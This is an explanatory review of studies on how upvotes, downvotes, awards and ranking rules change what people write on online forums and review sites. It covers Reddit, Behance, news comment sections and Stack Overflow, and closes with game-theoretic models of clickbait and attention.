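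Writers who received the award later posted more often and at greater length than writers who did not. *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty* (2019), a working paper on the same experiment, reports a 6.6 per cent higher probability of posting again and posts about 39.6 per cent longer. A conference version from the same year, *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty*, gives the same figure for posting again but reports posts 95.3 per cent longer. Both papers report increases, but the size of the effect on length apparently depends on the details of the analysis.

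The writers' new posts also became more similar to their own earlier work, particularly the post that had won the award. An early abstract of the study reports this result on three measures of similarity. TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Latent semantic analysis also matches related words, which it identifies because they tend to appear in the same texts. Doc2Vec trains a small neural network to place texts in a space, with similar ones close together.

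This is the best experimental evidence that recognition makes writers repeat themselves. Chance decided who received the award, so the award caused the difference. It is less clear what the writers were repeating. Someone who wins an award for the first chapter of a novel has good reason to post the second, which will share its characters and setting, and therefore much of its vocabulary. People who post again sooner are also more likely to be on the same subject, and longer texts can score as more alike because they have more words in common. The award may have led people to continue a story and write more, without making them copy the style that won the award.

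The effects on volume were strongest among newcomers, whose writing was already more novel than that of established members. Burtch and colleagues therefore concluded that awards would bring the community more novel writing overall, whereas the 2019 papers had called awards a double-edged sword. The Price equation shows how both could be right: average novelty rises as newcomers write a larger share of the posts, but falls as individual writers' posts become less novel.

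Whether average novelty rises depends on the sizes of the two effects. Suppose newcomers and established members write ten posts each, and the newcomers' posts average 0.6 on some scale of novelty while the established members' average 0.4. If awards lead the newcomers to write eleven posts, the community's average rises only if the newcomers' average stays above 0.591, so a fall of 0.01 would cancel the gain. The total amount of novel writing could still increase, which is the benefit Burtch and colleagues emphasised.

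The result also may not hold for other communities. *Assessing Peer Award Diversification on Reddit* (2023) points out that the experiment used one kind of award, very few communities and narrative writing. Oda, Makovi and colleagues ran a newer experiment in a wider range of communities and found almost no effect (*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, 2026). They selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users of 12 Reddit communities for general advice and knowledge. Most of these posts and comments received a one-dollar award with a short message, either from an apparently human account or from an obvious bot. The message praised the writer's logic, emotional tone or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. A control group received nothing.

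None of the eight combinations made people write more over the next twelve hours. Lottery awards from a bot seemed to make them write less, but this could be chance, because there were many comparisons and no correction for their number. Oda and colleagues also analysed the wording of 545 people who had written at least 50 words both before and after. Praise for logic didn't lead to more analytical language, and praise for emotional tone or moral integrity didn't lead to more emotional or moral language.

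In one respect, this study tests reinforcement more directly than the Gold experiment did, because the message told people which quality had earned the award. But each condition had only 50 to 68 people, and counting words from a dictionary could easily miss a change in how well somebody argues. The study also did not measure how similar the new posts were to the awarded ones.

Oda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference in output. Their awards came with a message, which people may have taken as an invitation to chat, and many recipients wrote back. Reddit abolished its old awards in 2023 and later introduced a more commercial system, so an award may mean less than it used to. With nine conditions, each group was also much smaller than in the Gold experiment. Any of these could explain why an effect on output disappeared, and the data can't distinguish between them.

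### Artists who changed direction

On a website for digital art, recognition had the opposite effect on content. In *Novelty in Content Creation*, Huang, Kaul and Narayanan report a randomised experiment in which some artists' work received extra attention and recognition. The team used machine learning to convert images into numerical features and compared the artists' new work with their old. Artists who received recognition then made more novel work than the control group did. Their new work differed more from both the recognised piece and the rest of their past work, and the result held under several ways of classifying the images.

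*Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing* (Huang and Narayanan, 2020) reports an experiment on Behance, a site owned by Adobe where artists post their work. Behance's curators keep a queue of projects they consider good enough to feature. The researchers randomly chose which artists in the queue would have a project featured during the next two months or so. The site displayed featured projects prominently and notified the artist's followers. The featured artists then posted more and spent more time in Adobe's design programs, so they were making new work as well as uploading old files.

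Both the artists and the writers who won Gold Awards produced more, but the artists' new work was less like their earlier work, while the writers' was more like theirs. The medium may partly explain the difference. Fiction often comes in instalments, while an artist's next project rarely continues the last one, so an artist can respond to success by producing more without repeating earlier work.

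Both teams compared new work with the same person's earlier work, including the piece that had won recognition, so the choice of comparison cannot explain the disagreement, but the features they compared may. If an illustrator drew a lighthouse and then a fox in exactly the same style, a measure based on images might count the fox as novel. A measure based on words might count a novelist's new chapter as similar even if the book had just switched from comedy to tragedy, because the characters' names would stay the same.

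Recipients also learned different things from the two kinds of recognition. Burtch told Bauer College of Business that people who receive a Reddit award don't know who gave it, why they gave it, or whether that person's opinion is typical. They know only that somebody liked the post, so writing another one like it is a sensible response. A featured artist learns that the site's curators think highly of her work, and she gains an audience. In the Behance experiment, the extra attention from other users accounted for all of the change in behaviour, and the site's endorsement had no separate effect. An artist with a new audience might want to show what else she can do.

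Other evidence suggests that the source of a reward matters. UCLA Anderson Review describes a working paper by Paridar, Honka and Ameri, who found that rewards from other users increased the volume and quality of contributions more than awards from the platform did. Jiang cites the same research, on a gaming forum, as showing that the two kinds of reward can have opposite effects on posting. But this evidence does not show which kind leads people to repeat themselves.

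The recipients also differed. The Gold Award went to randomly chosen posts, and newcomers reacted most. Everyone in the Behance experiment had already made work that curators wanted to feature. A newcomer with one success knows only one thing that works, while an experienced artist may feel secure enough to take a risk. This seems to me the most promising explanation, but neither experiment varied the medium, the reward and the recipient's experience separately.

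### Eleven million Reddit posts

Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, studied ordinary votes on a much larger scale, using 11 million posts made over four months of 2020 in 100 Reddit communities. In this observational study, they compared people whose post had just scored in the top quarter for their community with similar people whose post had scored in the bottom half. They also compared people whose post had received Gold with similar people whose post had not.

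To find similar people, the team trained a program to estimate how likely each author was to have a high-scoring post. It used the author's recent posting rate, average score and removals by moderators, the age of the account, the time of the post and common word pairs in its text. Within each community, the team sorted authors into ten bands by this estimate and compared those who had a high-scoring post with those in the same band who did not. They measured how much each group changed between the two weeks before the post and the two weeks after it. For example, if the successful group's average score rose from 20 to 33 and the other group's rose from 20 to 21, the estimated effect would be 12 points.

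| Change relative to similar users | After a high score | After Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of later posts | +57.11% | +19.28% |
| Posts per day | +2.24% | not estimated |
| Removals per day | −2.58% | not estimated |
| Difference in text from the rewarded post | +0.34% | no clear change |

The team left out two of the Gold results because the groups' trends already differed before the award. Apart from the rise in scores, the effects of a high score were tiny. The 57 per cent rise in scores was itself only 0.14 standard deviations, because scores on Reddit vary so widely.

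After a high score, people's posts became very slightly less like the successful one, the opposite of what the Gold experiment found. Both studies looked at text on Reddit, so the difference between text and images cannot fully explain the artists' behaviour. However, Lambert and colleagues warn that their measure may have missed repetition because many Reddit posts are little more than a title. Newer users' posts stayed closer to the successful post than those of longer-standing users, which fits the idea that experience matters.

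Matching is weaker evidence than random assignment because it can only make groups alike in ways that researchers have measured. Suppose Ben's posts usually score about 30 and Cleo's about 10, but he has been unlucky for the past fortnight and she has been lucky, so both averaged 20 on their last two posts. Matching on those averages would treat them as equivalent. Ben is more likely to have a post in the top quarter, and over the next two weeks his scores will probably return to 30 and hers to 10. Researchers would then attribute the 20-point difference to Ben's successful post, though neither writer had learned anything.

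Comparing changes over time removes stable differences between people, but here it makes luck in the first fortnight look like a change. It also can't remove the effect of anything else that changes at the same time as the score, such as Ben buying a better camera. Random assignment avoids both problems because Cleo and Ben are equally likely to be picked.

Comparing against posts in the bottom half is also a problem. The gap between the groups combines any encouragement from a high score with any effect of a low one, so we can't tell how either group would have done after an average post.

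Lambert and colleagues also found that a high score raised later scores less for people who were already scoring well. The learning rule predicts this, since these people should be less surprised by success. Luck would also produce this pattern, because people with unusually high recent scores are likely to fall back. Scores stayed higher for the full two weeks, and the team suggests that each new success may have acted as a further reward.

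Even if votes caused the higher scores, the writing may not have improved. A successful writer may have gained followers, or a reputation that makes voters more generous, as gold badges do on Stack Exchange. Moderators of r/AskHistorians, a community that values expert answers, don't consider upvotes a reliable sign of quality. The fall in removals is some evidence that people learned their community's rules, but it was very small. In Jiang's experiment, people chosen at random to receive an upvote wrote more answers of about the same quality, although one vote is a much weaker reward than a place in the top quarter.

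Writers can also raise their scores by posting different kinds of things. *The Language of Approval* (2025) examined what predicts awards in 100 Reddit communities. Several of the same factors also predict scores. Posts that were mostly questions had lower odds of an award (odds ratio 0.81), while posts that showed off creative work or an achievement had slightly higher odds (1.05). If Ana posted photographs of finished bicycles instead of asking how to fix her gears, she might win more awards without writing any better.

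## Punishment: what downvotes do to the writers who receive them

If upvotes encourage writers, downvotes should discourage them. Under the rule for learning from scores, a bad score for a long guide makes Ana less likely to write another. If she also posts less when she expects lower scores, she will write fewer guides of any kind. Psychologists call learning from consequences in this way *operant conditioning*. If it worked on forums as it does on laboratory rats, people who received downvotes would post less, and their later posts would contain less of whatever readers disliked.

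There are reasons to doubt both predictions. A downvote comes without an explanation, so Ana can't tell whether readers disliked the guide's length, its advice or its tone. She may also want to answer her critics or win the points back, both of which require posting again.

### Comments on four news sites

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, tested both predictions on the comment sections of CNN, Breitbart (politics), IGN (games) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment). Disqus, which provided the commenting software, gave them a complete record of 42 million comments and 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013.

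To decide what counts as a punishment, the team first asked 66 people how they would feel about various combinations of up to 20 upvotes and 20 downvotes. The share of upvotes explained 92 per cent of the variation in the average answers, compared with 88 per cent for upvotes minus downvotes and 41 per cent for upvotes alone. The team therefore used the share to classify comments with at least ten votes, treating the lowest quarter on each site as negatively evaluated and the highest quarter as positively evaluated.

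To compare similar people, Cheng and colleagues trained a program to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its wording alone, using pairs of adjacent words. They then looked for pairs of comments that the program rated almost identically, although voters had liked one and disliked the other. The two comments also had to be similar in length, and their writers had to have a similar number of past comments and share of upvotes on them. This produced 35,640 pairs on CNN. The team then looked at each writer's next three comments.

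The quality of people's wording, as rated by a program, fell on all four sites after a negative evaluation and did not change consistently after a positive one. In a separate comparison of people who had been posting equally often, those who received a negative evaluation then posted 30 per cent more frequently than before, those who received a positive one posted 20 per cent more frequently, and those who received no feedback posted 15 per cent less frequently. People who received a negative evaluation were also more likely to keep commenting than those who received a positive one, although the researchers could not match the two groups on how likely they had been to stay beforehand. Those who received a negative evaluation also downvoted other people more in the week after it than in the week before.

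Such differences in pace could change the mix of writers on a site by favouring those whose comments readers like least. Suppose a liked group, a disliked group and an ignored group each write a third of the comments. If each group changed its pace by the percentages above, the disliked group's share would rise to 39 per cent and the liked group's to 36, and the ignored group's would fall to 25.

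Voters also judged the punished authors more harshly than their wording seemed to deserve. On CNN, their later comments in the same thread received a share of upvotes 48 percentage points below the program's prediction, so a comment predicted to get 80 per cent upvotes would get 32. Somebody who calmed down and wrote something reasonable would still see a bad score, and would learn little from it. Cheng and colleagues accept that the gap might be smaller with a better program, since some of the missing upvotes may reflect faults in the text that theirs did not detect.

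### Whether the downvotes were the cause

The study defines a negative evaluation broadly, as a share of upvotes in the lowest quarter for the site. That quarter included comments with up to 73 per cent upvotes on CNN and up to 96 per cent on Breitbart, so a Breitbart comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote counted as negative. The team's own survey suggests that most people would presumably be pleased with that result.

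The program's ratings were also rough. Their average correlation with the real share of upvotes was 0.22, and they explained a quarter of the variation in human ratings of 171 comments. The ratings of paired comments differed by at most 0.0001, but with ratings this rough, the two comments can still differ a great deal in quality. If voters liked one and disliked the other, there was probably a reason, such as a factual error or an insult in everyday words.

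Bad comments tend to come in bursts. Suppose a commenter gets into an argument and spends an hour writing quickly and badly. The study's rating program recognises most of these comments as poor but mistakenly gives an early one a decent rating, so the study pairs it with a decent comment by somebody else. The arguer's next three comments will look worse and follow more quickly, even if the votes had no effect. Cheng and colleagues reply that quality fell about as much in other threads as in the original one, and that different people voted on each author's different comments. A single quarrel is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, but a person can carry a bad mood from one thread to the next.

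The matching may also have created part of the decline. On CNN, the average predicted share of upvotes was 0.810 for all the disliked comments and 0.885 for all the liked ones, but 0.828 for both groups in the pairs. The disliked comments in the pairs were therefore better worded than disliked comments in general, and we would expect their writers to do less well next time. By the same reasoning, the writers of the liked comments should have improved, but they did not consistently do so. They may have been weaker writers than most people with a liked comment, since their past comments averaged 67 per cent upvotes, compared with 83 per cent for the liked group before matching.

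The finding on frequency depends less on the program, but people also posted more after positive evaluations. A comment with ten votes is probably in a busy discussion, which gives its writer a reason to return whether the votes were up or down. Only the gap between the 20 and 30 per cent figures suggests an effect specific to downvotes.

The experiments with random downvotes can't establish how downvotes affect writers, because Muchnik's team and Glenski and Weninger tracked the comments rather than the people who wrote them.

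Sites also differ in how visibly they display disliked comments. A contributor to *Research about online communities with upvotes and downvotes*, a LessWrong discussion of the study, points out that some sites leave them as visible as popular ones. Writers of disliked comments lose no readers on those sites. On sites that rank such comments lower, people might write more of them even as visitors read fewer.

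### Winning back lost karma

Deolankar, Fong and Sriram came closer to an experiment in *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation* (2026), a study of Reddit in the *Journal of Marketing Research*. They compared equal losses of karma, some easier to notice than others. People pay most attention to the first digit of a number, so a user whose karma falls from 101 to 99 should notice the loss more than one whose karma falls from 102 to 100. Whether a user started from 101 or 102 is largely luck, so if the first user then behaves differently from the second, the likely reason is that the first noticed the loss.

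*What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of 17,525 users over 61 days, covering nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 communities. After a noticeable loss of karma, people were more likely to post again. They kept commenting in the communities where they had been downvoted and also tried new ones. Fong told Dolan that people tend to post more until their karma returns to its earlier level, and the research team thinks they do this to repair their reputation.

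The method deals well with the main problem in the 2014 study because it doesn't require judging whether two comments were equally good. But both people in the example have received downvotes, so the comparison shows only what noticing the loss adds, not the full effect of a downvote. The first person has also dropped below 100, and some of her extra posting may come from wanting to get back above a round number. The recovery pattern could also have another explanation, since most people's karma rises as they keep posting, and a burst of activity that faded after a few days could seem to end because the karma recovered.

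The team measured tone with Google software that identifies the topics in a text and rates the strength of feeling about each. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension*, which describes an earlier version of the study, explains that the team compared comments whose score fell from positive to negative with other comments by the same user whose score fell without changing sign. After an intense comment's score turned negative, the user's next mention of the topic was milder. Upvotes had no equivalent effect.

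Suppose Ana calls a brand of gear hub "criminal garbage" and her comment's score drops from 2 to −3. The next time she mentions the brand, she calls it "unreliable". If she had never mentioned it again, the study would have had no second comment to measure, so the result covers only people who return to a topic. The researchers also leave open whether it would hold for politics, religion or sport, where people feel more strongly.

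| | News sites (Cheng and colleagues) | Reddit (Deolankar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of posting | More | More, until karma recovered |
| Where people posted | More likely to stay on the site than after praise | In the same communities, and in some new ones |
| Writing | Worse wording | Milder, if the first comment was intense |
| Votes on other people's comments | Harsher | Not measured |

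The two studies agree that downvotes don't silence people. The abstract of the Reddit study, reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026), compares negative feedback with no feedback, and the 2014 study found the same difference. Dolan gives only the direction of the Reddit effects, so it is unclear whether they are nearly as large as the changes on the news sites.

The studies appear to conflict about the writing itself, possibly because the 2014 program rated wording by whether it usually earned upvotes, and milder wording may earn fewer. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024) examined members of four political communities on Reddit, two on the left and two on the right. Members who also took part in r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, generally wrote less hostile comments than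 similar members who didn't. They also received between 3 and 19 per cent fewer upvotes per comment in their home communities. Efstratiou can't say whether the milder language was the reason. If it was, a commenter who softened her tone could count as improving in the Reddit study but as getting worse in the 2014 one.

People may also differ in how they react to downvotes. Efstratiou cites research in which some Reddit users expressed more negative feelings after downvotes and more positive ones after upvotes. Users could soften on average even if a minority get angrier.

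### Leaving or staying

Das and Lavoie's model of where Reddit users post implies that people should drift away from communities that respond poorly to them. Efstratiou looked for this drift among 76,800 people who commented in r/changemyview during 2018, using all 10.1 million comments they wrote on Reddit that year. Efstratiou classified each comment by location (r/changemyview, one of the person's three main communities, or elsewhere) and score (good, bad or neutral), then estimated where the person would comment next after each possible sequence.

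People nearly always kept commenting in the same kind of place. After three comments there, the probability that the next one would be there too was between 91 and 98 per cent, regardless of the votes. In r/changemyview, the probability was 0.4 per cent higher after three downvoted comments than after three upvoted ones.

This is good evidence that people don't leave in the middle of a discussion, but weaker evidence about what they do over the next month. The main analysis started a new sequence whenever somebody paused for more than eight hours, and people who reply quickly may not have seen the votes on their last comment. A record of where people comment next also leaves out those who stop commenting. Efstratiou leaves the long-term effect open and cites research on the QAnon conspiracy community, in which people who eventually left had already been getting lower scores on their dissenting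 comments. The low scores may have driven them out, or these people may already have been losing their belief in the conspiracy, which would explain the dissent, the scores and the departure.

On Stack Overflow, downvotes seem to make people leave. The site used to deduct some reputation from members who downvoted a question. Once it stopped, a question could attract more downvotes without being any worse. Yang (2020), in *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation*, used the change to estimate how downvotes affect people who ask questions. Those who were downvoted became less likely to ask or answer again, but the ones who returned wrote longer posts. Yang takes the extra length as a sign that they were trying harder to avoid further downvotes.

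The members who returned may also have written differently from those who left, even before the downvotes. Suppose five members usually write 50 words and five usually write 150, so the average is 100. If downvotes drive away four of the brief writers and none of the others, the average among those who return is 133 words, though nobody is writing more than before. Comparing each member's later posts with her own earlier ones would avoid this problem.

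Downvotes drive away people who ask about programming but not people who comment on the news. This may be because a commenter is often taking part in an argument, and a downvote gives her more to argue about. Someone asking why her program crashes needs an answer, and she can look for it elsewhere. The askers may also have been newer to the site. Efstratiou mentions earlier research suggesting that new members of question-and-answer sites decide whether to continue partly by the scores of their questions.

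Getting no feedback can be worse for reviewers than getting downvotes, which at least show that somebody read the review. Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2023), in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, found that people on a restaurant-review site were more likely to stay after negative feedback than after none. *Any feedback is welcome*, another study of a review site, found that negative feedback also led to better and more frequent reviews than no feedback did, and warned against simply removing the downvote button.

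### Sites that removed the downvote

One restaurant-review site removed the downvote. *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* (Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) compared reviews from before and after the change using a regression discontinuity in time, in which researchers fit one trend to the period before a change and another to the period after, and attribute any sudden jump between the two to the change. The site got fewer reviews after the removal, but their quality was higher.

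The number of reviews fell most among long-standing members, while the gains in quality came mainly from reviewers with few followers. Yu and colleagues suggest that some people found the new rule unfair and wrote less, while those who kept writing tried harder to stand out. If so, the drop in reviews is not simply the reverse of the extra posting that follows a downvote, because a long-standing member who had never received a downvote could still resent losing the downvote button.

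The quality result seems to contradict *Any feedback is welcome*, but the two studies made different comparisons. *Any feedback is welcome* compared people who received negative feedback with people on the same site who received none. Yu and colleagues compared a whole site with and without downvoting, a change that affected everyone who had ever worried about getting a downvote. A downvote might encourage the person who receives it and still make other reviewers cautious. Yu and colleagues also can't rule out that the site changed something else at about the same time.

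*Haters Gonna Hate?* (Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from a forum that removed downvotes, where replies then mentioned product features more often and covered more varied topics. *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, a draft paper about Reddit, reports that when the button was hidden, people commented less and used less negative and less positive language, leaving the balance about the same.

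In *Penalty or Reward?*, Shen, Liu and Wang (2025) estimated what would happen if Amazon stopped penalising its reviewers. Their state-space model treats each reviewer's motivation as a hidden quantity that carries over from one period to the next and that feedback raises or lowers. They inferred motivation from how often the person reviewed and how much effort went into each review. In the fitted model, negative votes and losses of reputation both increased motivation, and losing reputation had more effect on anonymous and less experienced reviewers.

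The team then ran the model without each kind of penalty. The figures in *Penalty or Reward?* are:

| Penalty removed | Likelihood of reviewing, short term | Likelihood of reviewing, long term | Effort, short term | Effort, long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | −7.85% | −2.39% | −14.82% | −4.50% |
| Loss of reputation | −2.82% | −1.40% | −7.52% | −3.45% |

Negative feedback has a larger effect than losing reputation in both the short and long term, but its effect fades faster. Less than a third of it remains in the long term, compared with about half for lost reputation. This would make sense if people soon get over a bad vote but keep seeing their lower reputation on their profile.

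Removing negative feedback led to fewer reviews both on the restaurant site and in the simulation of Amazon. But quality rose on the restaurant site, while effort fell in the simulation. Both results could be right, because more effort doesn't always produce a better review. The simulation assumes that people would respond to a new rule as they had responded to differences in feedback under the old one, so it can't represent someone who resents the change, or someone who finally dares to write an unpopular review. The restaurant site is therefore a better guide to what happens when downvotes are actually removed.

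### What writers can learn from a downvote

The evidence is strongest for how downvotes affect the amount people write. In comment sections and on review sites, people who receive downvotes usually write more than people who receive no response, and most of them stay. People who ask questions on Stack Overflow are the clearest exception. The simple prediction that downvotes discourage people from writing therefore fails for commenters who enjoy an argument, the group that has worried forum designers most.

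The evidence on how downvotes affect the quality of writing is much less clear, partly because researchers have measured predicted upvotes, length and effort, none of which is the same as good writing. There is better evidence that downvoted writers soften their language, but it comes from one study and applies to people who had expressed themselves strongly and then returned to the same subject.

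Downvotes may not help even a writer who wants to improve, because some are given for reasons other than the quality of the work. Freimane (2024) found in *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity* that women on YouTube received more dislikes than men for comparable videos while the site displayed dislike counts. The difference disappeared once YouTube hid the counts.

Moderators can explain why they removed a post, and this seems to help. UF Warrington College of Business describes a study of about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 communities whose posts moderators had removed. The users later broke fewer rules and wrote posts that scored better, and they improved more if they had received an explanation. Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, since a removed post is likely to be worse than its author's usual work. That can't easily account for the greater improvement among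 users who received explanations, although moderators may have reserved explanations for people who seemed willing to listen.

Forums can also make downvotes less noticeable without abolishing them. *[Meta] Hiding negative karma notifications by default* argues that LessWrong should do this because most people react more strongly to criticism than to praise. The aim is for an upvote one day and a downvote the next to have little net effect on a writer's behaviour. If Deolankar and colleagues are right, hiding the losses would also stop some people from posting more to win back their karma.

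## Incentive: writing deliberately for the score

Suppose the moderators of Ana's cycling forum want people to be brief, so they announce that no long guide can score more than 5. After her first three guides, Ana expected about 15 from a long guide and 9 from a short one. If she learns only from results, the announcement makes no difference, and she would have to post five long guides, each scoring 5, before she expected less from a long guide than from a short one. If she is writing for the score, she can switch to short guides the same evening.

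A strategic writer may base her expectations about what will score well on a published rule, other people's results or a guess about what readers like. These expectations can therefore change her writing before anyone has voted on it, whereas reinforcement requires votes on her own earlier posts.

A sudden switch doesn't prove that Ana wants the points, since the announcement may have persuaded her that long guides are tiresome. Many writers probably change partly for the points and partly because they've been persuaded, as Jiang's experiment with extra upvotes on Stack Overflow suggested.

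### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. A high score on a forum can mislead readers in two different ways.

A post's score can mislead readers even if nobody writes for it. Suppose the score is the sum of the post's quality, its surface appeal (such as a catchy title) and luck. The three vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A post that scores 30 points above average will then typically be only 10 points above average in quality, and the other 20 will come from appeal and luck. Among a thousand such posts, the top scorer would be about 19 points above average in quality, while the best post would be about 32 points above. Voting still helps, because a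 post picked at random would typically be no better than average.

Scores can also mislead because writers learn what raises their scores and put their effort there. Google's PageRank worked well at first because people linked to pages they found useful, without thinking about Google. Once website owners knew that links counted, some built link farms, groups of pages that exist only to link to other pages, and a link became weaker evidence of quality.

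A forum can reduce the effect of luck by waiting for more votes, but waiting doesn't stop writers from chasing votes. A larger audience gives them more reason to do so.

### Ten hours of effort

Suppose Ana has ten hours for her next guide. Each hour she spends on substance, such as testing the repair, adds 1 to both the guide's quality and its score. Each hour on the headline adds 2 to the score and nothing to the quality. If she wants to write the best guide she can, she spends all ten hours on substance, and both quality and score are 10. If she wants the highest score, she spends all ten on the headline and gets a score of 20 for a guide with a quality of 0.

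Every hour a writer moves from substance to the headline raises her guide's score by 1 and lowers its quality by 1. If everyone on the forum had ten hours and divided them differently, the highest-scoring guides would be the worst ones. If nobody spent time on headlines and people differed only in how many hours they worked, score and quality would match perfectly, and anyone who tested the score at that stage would find nothing wrong with it.

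The result is so extreme because the example assumes that the tenth hour on a headline adds as much as the first. In practice, a headline soon gets about as good as it can be. Suppose the first hour adds 2 points and each further hour adds 40 per cent less than the one before. The second hour then adds 1.2 points and the third adds 0.72, which is less than an hour spent on substance would add, so Ana should stop working on the headline after two hours.

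The best way to raise the score also depends on how people vote. Suppose some voters read the whole guide and ignore the headline, so that an hour on the headline adds 2 points multiplied by the share of other voters. Once more than half of voters read the whole guide, an hour on substance adds more points than an hour on the headline. If these readers also dislike overworked headlines and take off a point for each hour spent on one, the threshold falls to a third.

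| Ana wants the highest score, and | Hours on the headline | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| every headline hour adds 2 points | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| each headline hour adds 40% less than the last | 2 | 11.2 | 8 |
| 60% of voters read the guide and ignore the headline | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If Glenski and colleagues are right that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on, people who post links there have good reason to work on the title. Ana may also care about quality, and if she values a point of quality more than a point of score, she will spend all ten hours on substance even in the first case.

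### When competition for attention raises quality

Other people are making the same calculation as Ana, and her best choice depends on what they do. Game theorists study such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. Ghosh's 2012 survey, *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, describes a model that she and McAfee published in 2011. In the model, contributors want as many people as possible to see their work, but better work takes more effort. Each person decides whether to contribute and, if so, how good to make the contribution. People keep joining until the attention they can expect is no longer worth the effort.

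If attention doesn't depend on quality, the model predicts many bad contributions. Suppose a forum splits 1,000 views equally among all posts, and a writer needs 5 views to make even a minimum-effort post worthwhile. People will keep posting until there are 200 posts with 5 views each. Nobody will put in more than the minimum effort, because a better post would also get 5 views.

As a remedy, Ghosh and McAfee propose that a site first show each contribution to a fixed number of people and remove it unless all of them like it. Suppose a reader has a 90 per cent chance of liking one guide and a 99 per cent chance of liking another. With ten raters, the first guide survives 35 per cent of the time and the second 90 per cent. With a hundred raters, the first almost never survives, and the second survives 37 per cent of the time. A small improvement in quality can therefore bring a large gain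 in attention. Ghosh and McAfee proved that, as its audience grows, a site can choose the number of raters so that quality approaches the best possible while the number of contributions keeps growing.

Voting forums rank posts instead of removing all but the unanimous favourites. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content*, Ghosh and Hummel (2014) found that ranking also produces high quality. When there is enough attention to compete for, even the worst contribution in equilibrium comes close to the best possible quality. They compared ranking with a rule that divides attention in proportion to upvotes. Under the proportional rule, a guide with 110 upvotes gets 10 per cent more readers than one with 100. Under ranking, it appears above the other guide and may get several times as many readers, so the writer has more reason to make a small improvement.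 Ranking therefore produces higher quality, but the proportional rule attracts more contributions.

Competition can be too harsh when attention is scarcer, as on a question-and-answer site. Hiding weak answers punishes poor work, but it also reduces the total reward for answering. Ghosh reports that, when a minimal answer takes little effort to write, the site gets the best results by hiding only the worst answer and giving all the others as much attention as it can.

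In a more recent model (Nguyen, 2025, *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*), new work has to pass a short test before the platform promotes it. A creator's incentive to improve the work depends on how much a small improvement raises the chance of passing. If extra work would raise that chance from 40 to 60 per cent, it may be worth doing, but if nearly everything passes, it isn't. For a fixed amount of attention, the platform gives the strongest incentive by guaranteeing that attention early. Most forums don't guarantee a new post any particular number of early readers.

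Ghosh and her co-authors make two assumptions that favour ranking. The first is that votes depend on quality, with some randomness, but not on earlier votes or on what the voter hopes to gain. The second is that quality is a single quantity, so a writer can only become more popular by writing something better, which rules out cases like Ana's headline.

### Clickbait and quality together

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models writers who choose how much quality and how many tricks to put into a post. A platform ranks the posts by engagement (clicks, viewing time, reposts and the like). Both quality and tricks increase engagement, but tricks take less effort for the same gain. Readers like quality and dislike tricks, and they skip any post that would leave them worse off than doing something else.

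In the paper's simplest example, a post with quality *q* and tricks *g* has

engagement = q + g

cost to the writer = q + γ × g

benefit to the reader = q − g ÷ t + α

The cost of tricks, γ, is between 0 and 1. The reader's tolerance for tricks is *t*, and α is the benefit of a post the writer put no effort into. Each reader sees the post with the highest engagement among those with a benefit of at least 0, and being seen is worth 1 to the writer.

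Take two writers and set *t* and α to 1. A reader will then put up with one unit of tricks in a post of no quality, and with one more unit for each unit of quality. Because tricks are the cheaper way to gain engagement, a writer who competes hard uses as many as the reader will tolerate, and adds quality only so that the reader will tolerate more. In equilibrium, each writer varies the total effort at random, so that the other can't reliably outdo it by a little. Solving the example for different ways of choosing posts gives these averages:

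| How the platform chooses posts | Quality of the post read | Benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1.00 |
| By engagement, with free tricks | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, with tricks at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When writers compete for engagement, readers get higher-quality posts than they would if posts were chosen at random, but they end up worse off. The tricks writers use to win engagement cancel out everything readers gain from the quality, and readers would have preferred a plain post that took no effort to write.

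Making tricks harder also lowers quality, from 0.67 to 0.14. Each writer competes until the effort is as great as the attention is worth, and any effort that tricks require is effort that would otherwise go into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, so that writers don't waste effort working out how to game them.

Search engines, by contrast, usually keep their rules secret to make gaming harder. Secrecy would do better in the model if it kept some writers from ever finding the tricks. The model also assumes that readers can judge a post before they open it. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is a serious one for clickbait, which works because readers can't judge the post from its headline.

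The advice depends on readers being alike as well. If they fall into *N* groups with very different tolerance for tricks, a writer can realistically aim at only one group, which is about 1/*N* of the readers, and so puts in correspondingly little effort. The paper includes cases in which tricks take no effort but average quality is at most 1/*N*, compared with 0.67 under ranking by quality. With enough groups, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. But differences between readers don't always make things worse. In some cases with two fairly similar groups, readers do better under ranking by engagement than under random choice.

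In this model, when all readers are identical and tricks take effort, posts with more tricks are never lower in quality than posts with fewer. Writers can increase their total effort, and those who use the most tricks need the highest quality to keep their readers. Ana, by contrast, had a fixed ten hours, so every hour she spent on the headline left one less for the substance.

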